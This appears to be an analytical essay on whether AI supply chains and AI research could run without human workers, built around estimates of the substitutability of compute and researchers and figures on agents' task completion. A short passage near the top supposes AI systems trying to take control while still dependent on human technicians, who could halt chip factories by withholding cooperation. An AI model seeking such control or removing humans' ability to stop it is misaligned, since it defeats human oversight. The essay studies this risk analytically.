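The American energy data suggest that few substitutes for human workers would be ready by default. Firms could presumably have saved much more fuel in the 1960s than they did, but fuel was cheap, and energy efficiency hardly improved until the price rose. The owner of a chip factory likewise has little reason to replace the last few technicians while they keep coming to work. An AI supply chain could therefore have a high long-run elasticity for years and still be unable to survive a sudden loss of its human workers.

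The same gap would affect people's bargaining power if AI systems tried to take control while they still needed workers. Technicians could stop a chip factory by refusing to cooperate, even if robots could eventually do their jobs. They would keep that power until the robots were built and installed, which might take several years if nobody had started, or no time if the robots were ready for use.

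## Substitution between compute and researchers in AI development

How soon robots could replace the last technicians depends partly on how fast AI research advances. Research is the only part of the AI supply chain for which economists have directly estimated an elasticity of substitution. Unlike the rest of the chain, new research isn't necessary for AI systems to keep running or copy themselves. But if machines could not yet do everything people do, they would need research to learn the rest.

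AI research combines thinking with experiments, and experiments need compute. A team short of chips might plan its experiments more carefully or run smaller ones. The elasticity of substitution between thinking and compute measures how well thinking can make up for scarce compute, and it determines how much faster research could go on existing chips.

Whether AI systems can do the thinking in research without people is a separate question from how easily thinking can replace compute, and only the first directly concerns dependence on people. A laboratory might still need a person to decide what to study even if it had plenty of chips, and it could still run short of chips after replacing all its human researchers. The elasticity between thinking and compute affects dependence on people only indirectly. If thinking can't replace experiments, faster research requires more chips, and people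 still run the factories that make them.

### An estimate from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ between research compute and researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do AI research could set off a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating without more hardware. In their model, such an explosion is plausible if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of compute limits research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then explode only if each discovery made the next one so much easier that human researchers could have caused the explosion by themselves, a condition they consider fairly implausible.

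They had 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. Their basic equation is

ln(K/H) = σ·ln(w/r) + constant

where K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the average wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. This is the simplest method of estimating σ between capital and labor, applied to compute and researchers. The estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make compute and researchers good substitutes.

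Whitfill and Wu then tried a different measure of compute. As a company's models get larger, its experiments may have to grow too, because a result from a tiny model may not hold for a huge one. So they replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could pay for, which is research compute divided by the compute used for training, T. The equation becomes

ln(K/H) = σ·ln(w/r) + (1−σ)·ln T + constant

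This time the estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the Leontief case, in which extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

### Why the same data give opposite answers

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute, and a laboratory responds by using 380 times as much research compute per employee. This implies an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58.

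Suppose the laboratory's training runs have meanwhile become a thousand times larger. A near-frontier experiment then needs a thousand times as much compute, so it costs 100 times as much relative to wages as before. The laboratory can run 62 percent fewer of these experiments per employee. This is a small drop for a 100-fold increase in relative price, and it implies a σ of about 0.2.

Economists who study capital and labor face the same difficulty in separating the effects of prices from those of technology. If larger models make each unit of compute less useful for research, technology has changed in a way the basic equation leaves out. The term containing T corrects for this, but only if experiments must grow in proportion to the models.

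Whitfill and Wu don't commit to either result. The data for the basic equation are better, but if that equation were right, adding training compute to it should not have changed the estimate of σ. The large change is a good reason to doubt the basic equation's estimate of 2.58. It doesn't establish that σ is zero, because the second equation could be wrong too.

The paper's weakest data are its figures for research compute, which are inferred rather than observed. They rest on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, a ratio the paper applies to every company and year. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so the paper warns that its second estimate could be badly wrong. Using a fixed ratio also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, which helps explain why the equation accounts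 for 98 percent of the variation in the data.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate, that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. An incorrect ratio would not by itself bias σ, because the constant would absorb the error, but a ratio that changed over time could bias it considerably.

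Whitfill and Wu list many other weaknesses. Their headcounts include product and operations staff, many of their wage figures come from job postings, and they had to guess which chips each company used. The model treats all researchers as equally good. Wages and compute use may influence each other, or both may respond to something else. Whitfill and Wu tried to correct for this by using local wages, which gave similar results.

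Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their other checks as qualitatively similar, but calculating the price of compute differently lowers the basic estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10, so compute and researchers could be either complements or substitutes. Using only data from 2020 onward gives 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, which is also compatible with either. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

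### A ceiling on the speed of research

Before this estimate existed, the debate relied on data from other industries. Epoch AI argued in a blog post that thinking and experiments are probably complements in AI research, as inputs often are elsewhere. It acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate for AI, but cited an early version of Oberfield and Raval's work on American manufacturing, which put σ at 0.7. At that value, a software-driven acceleration would die out before AI became ten times more efficient.

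To answer this, Tom Davidson calculates in a note for Forethought how fast research could go with unlimited thinking and today's compute. If compute has weight a in the CES function and ρ is negative, the maximum speed is a^(1/ρ) times today's. Davidson sets a at one half. The last column of the table instead uses two thirds, roughly compute's share of OpenAI's research spending as estimated in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025).

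| ρ | σ | Maximum speed, compute's weight one half | Maximum speed, compute's weight two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 | 2.8 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 7.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | 58 |
| 0 | 1 | no limit | no limit |

Davidson finds a maximum below 10 implausible and doubts that it is even below 30. He argues that researchers with unlimited time to think could design much better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, and improve every part of the software. He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. This range depends heavily on the weight he chose for compute. If that weight is two thirds, a maximum of 30 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.12 instead of −0.2. The range also depends on his intuition about the maximum speed, which nobody has tested.

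Some of Davidson's other arguments are more persuasive. The studies of manufacturing typically cover only about a twofold change in the ratio of labor to capital, whereas the number of automated researchers might grow by many orders of magnitude. Those studies also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that AI progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company.

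Davidson also argues that the scarce input is experiments, not compute. If better algorithms halve the compute an experiment needs, the same chips can run twice as many. A skeptic could reply that only near-frontier experiments matter, and those need more compute as models grow. Davidson answers that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run had fallen over the previous ten years without slowing algorithmic progress. That is good evidence against a strict limit, but training compute was growing rapidly throughout, which may have made some of the new algorithms useful. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that past algorithmic progress helped large models much more than small ones. If so, progress could stall once training runs stopped growing, even with unlimited thinking.

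Davidson says that values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 make little difference early on. With equal weights and a thousand times as much thinking, research would go about 10 times as fast at −0.2 and 32 times as fast at 0. With 100,000 times as much thinking, it would go about 20 times as fast at −0.2 and 316 times as fast at 0. He put the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40 percent. He defined such an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware.

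Even a σ of 1, which removes the ceiling, might not be enough for progress to feed on itself. Ho and Whitfill estimate how many times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles once. Progress feeds on itself if that number is above 1, as their central estimates are for several areas of AI. But if compute has a weight of two thirds in a Cobb-Douglas function, doubling cognitive work without adding compute raises research input by only 26 percent. That cuts their estimates to a third, which puts them all below 1.

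### Doing without the CES function

Part of this disagreement comes from the CES function, which calculates this month's research from this month's inputs and leaves out how discoveries change the inputs available later. Suppose a discovery halves the compute needed for each experiment and for each AI researcher. The same chips can then support twice as many of both, so research effort doubles whatever the elasticity σ is. The elasticity matters only if one grows faster than the other, for example because larger models require larger experiments.

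Ho and Whitfill describe an alternative model, proposed by the economist Philip Trammell, in which the current quality of the software limits how quickly extra research can improve it. Even an unlimited number of researchers could not make all their discoveries in five minutes, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. But this model is harder to estimate.

Cunningham and colleagues think too little is known about the returns to intelligence to choose a function for how people, AI systems and experiments combine, so they propose directly measuring how much research productivity rises when AI becomes slightly more capable. In their rough calculation, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7 on this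 index. Anthropic's engineers reported becoming four times as productive over a 16-point improvement, which is about 9 percent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the reported gain is an overestimate, but that the effect of each point is growing.

This approach avoids the worst guesses about σ, but a small change in AI capability doesn't show where a bottleneck would begin, and neither does the loss of a few technicians.

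### Fewer tasks that only people can do

None of these estimates shows whether AI systems can do the thinking without people. Tadepalli (2026) addresses this more directly with a model published in October in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He objects to models in which enough weak researchers can always match a strong one, because they imply that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

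Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks, as Korinek and Suh do for the whole economy. The share β of tasks that AI systems can do grows as the systems become more capable, and σ between tasks is again below 1.

He sets σ at 0.61, a value that comes from an Epoch AI model of automation and was not estimated for AI research. If AI can do a share β of the tasks, then with unlimited AI labor research can reach at most (1−β)^(−1/(1−σ)) times what the same people could do alone. When AI can do half of the tasks, that limit is about 6 times, so it would take 170 people to match 1,000 researchers who work without AI. At 90 percent the limit is about 370 times, and it would take three people. At 99 percent it is about 130,000 times, and it would take a small fraction of one person's time.

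At any of these levels, though, research would stop if everyone left. The model assumes that the share of tasks only people can do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Tadepalli notes that this assumption makes the model unsuited to studying full automation.

AI progress can keep accelerating on fixed hardware only if AI systems improve quickly enough in two ways. They must become capable of more tasks, or the work left to people will hold research back. They must also need less compute to run, or the chips will support too few AI researchers. Tadepalli scores each kind of progress so that a value above 1 means it is fast enough. His central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both are above 1 in 49 percent of his simulations. He warns that this percentage is not the probability of an intelligence explosion.

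The elasticity, σ, hardly affects whether an explosion occurs in his model. Knowing it exactly would remove about 2 percent of the uncertainty, whereas knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent. At his central values for everything else, the capability score would still be about 1.35 if σ were 0. But he considers only values of σ up to 0.83 and leaves out compute for experiments, so his result doesn't answer Epoch AI's objection.

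The capability score is high because AI is taking over tasks quickly. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a 50 percent success rate, and this length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the research work still left to people. If we count only the progress that comes from better software, the human share would shrink by roughly 69 percent a year, compared with Jones and Tonetti's figure of 1.7 percent for US private business since 1950.

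The two rates measure different things. METR's suite consists of software and research tasks done on a computer, and Tadepalli used only 96 of them to estimate how work is distributed by length. His calculation doesn't show how quickly machines are learning to repair etching equipment.

### Which research tasks still need people

Cunningham and colleagues think people could become the bottleneck if AI systems can help with only some parts of research, for example because the systems lack taste, the judgment about which ideas are worth pursuing. They cite an Anthropic test in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. This is some evidence that taste won't be a lasting bottleneck, though choosing between options is easier than thinking of them.

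They also show how AI's uneven ability could produce a burst of progress that soon ends. Suppose two processes each account for half of a model's computing cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminates that process's cost, overall efficiency only doubles. Further progress then depends on people improving the other process.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, gives figures on this unevenness. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company estimated that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that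 involved writing the code that runs finished models.

These figures cast doubt on Tadepalli's assumption that AI systems can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. The figures differ much more between monitoring and writing code than between the two lengths of task. People may therefore be left with particular kinds of task, which AI systems might not take over just by becoming able to do longer tasks.

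A completion rate measures how often a machine succeeds at a given task, not how much extra machine work would make up for losing people, so it isn't an elasticity of substitution. The same completion rate is compatible with different values of σ between tasks. For example, a completion rate of 46 percent could be treated, generously, as the automated share of all AI research. With unlimited AI labor, research could then reach 1.9 times the level that people could achieve alone if σ were 0, 3.4 times if it were 0.5, and 4.9 times if it were 0.61.

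An agent that succeeds 25 percent of the time may not need people for the other 75 percent, because it could try again. If attempts succeeded or failed independently and the agent could recognize a success, ten attempts would produce working code 94 percent of the time. More attempts would not help if they all failed for the same reason, or if only a person could tell which one had worked. OpenAI's figures would be better evidence of whether AI could work without people if they included the results of repeated attempts with no human checking.

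The amount of work agents do is also a poor guide to whether people are still necessary. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents produced more than three days of research output for each day its human researchers worked. But *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that OpenAI still considers people central to AI development. Both could be true if people do the tasks that agents can't.

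Tadepalli reports that Anthropic has divided its model research and development into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far each is automated. The company published only the totals, so outsiders can't see which categories still depend on people.

### Experiments that could measure the elasticity

In 2025, Ho and Whitfill proposed that laboratories give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they discover. Whitfill and Wu also planned randomized trials. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still hoped AI companies would provide data from such an experiment, but with both staff and compute varied. Because this would be expensive, they suggested using AI labor in place of people, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

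Doubling the number of researchers would probably reveal little about how well they can substitute for compute. The table gives illustrative figures from the CES formula for how much research would increase if compute stayed fixed, assuming thinking and compute started with equal weights.

| Amount of thinking | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.47 |
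| 10 times | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 times | 1 | 2.0 | 10 | 35 |

An experiment that changed the ratio of researchers to compute twofold could show whether the two are needed in strictly fixed proportions, but distinguishing an elasticity of 0.5 from one of 2.58 would require measuring research output to within a few percent. A tenfold change would make the difference obvious. A company can't hire ten times as many researchers for a month-long trial, but it could run ten times as many AI agents while holding the compute for their experiments fixed.

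Such a trial would measure how well thinking replaces compute. To test whether AI can replace the researchers, a company would have to give some projects to agents alone, let them choose what to try and judge whether it worked, and compare the results with those of teams of people and agents.
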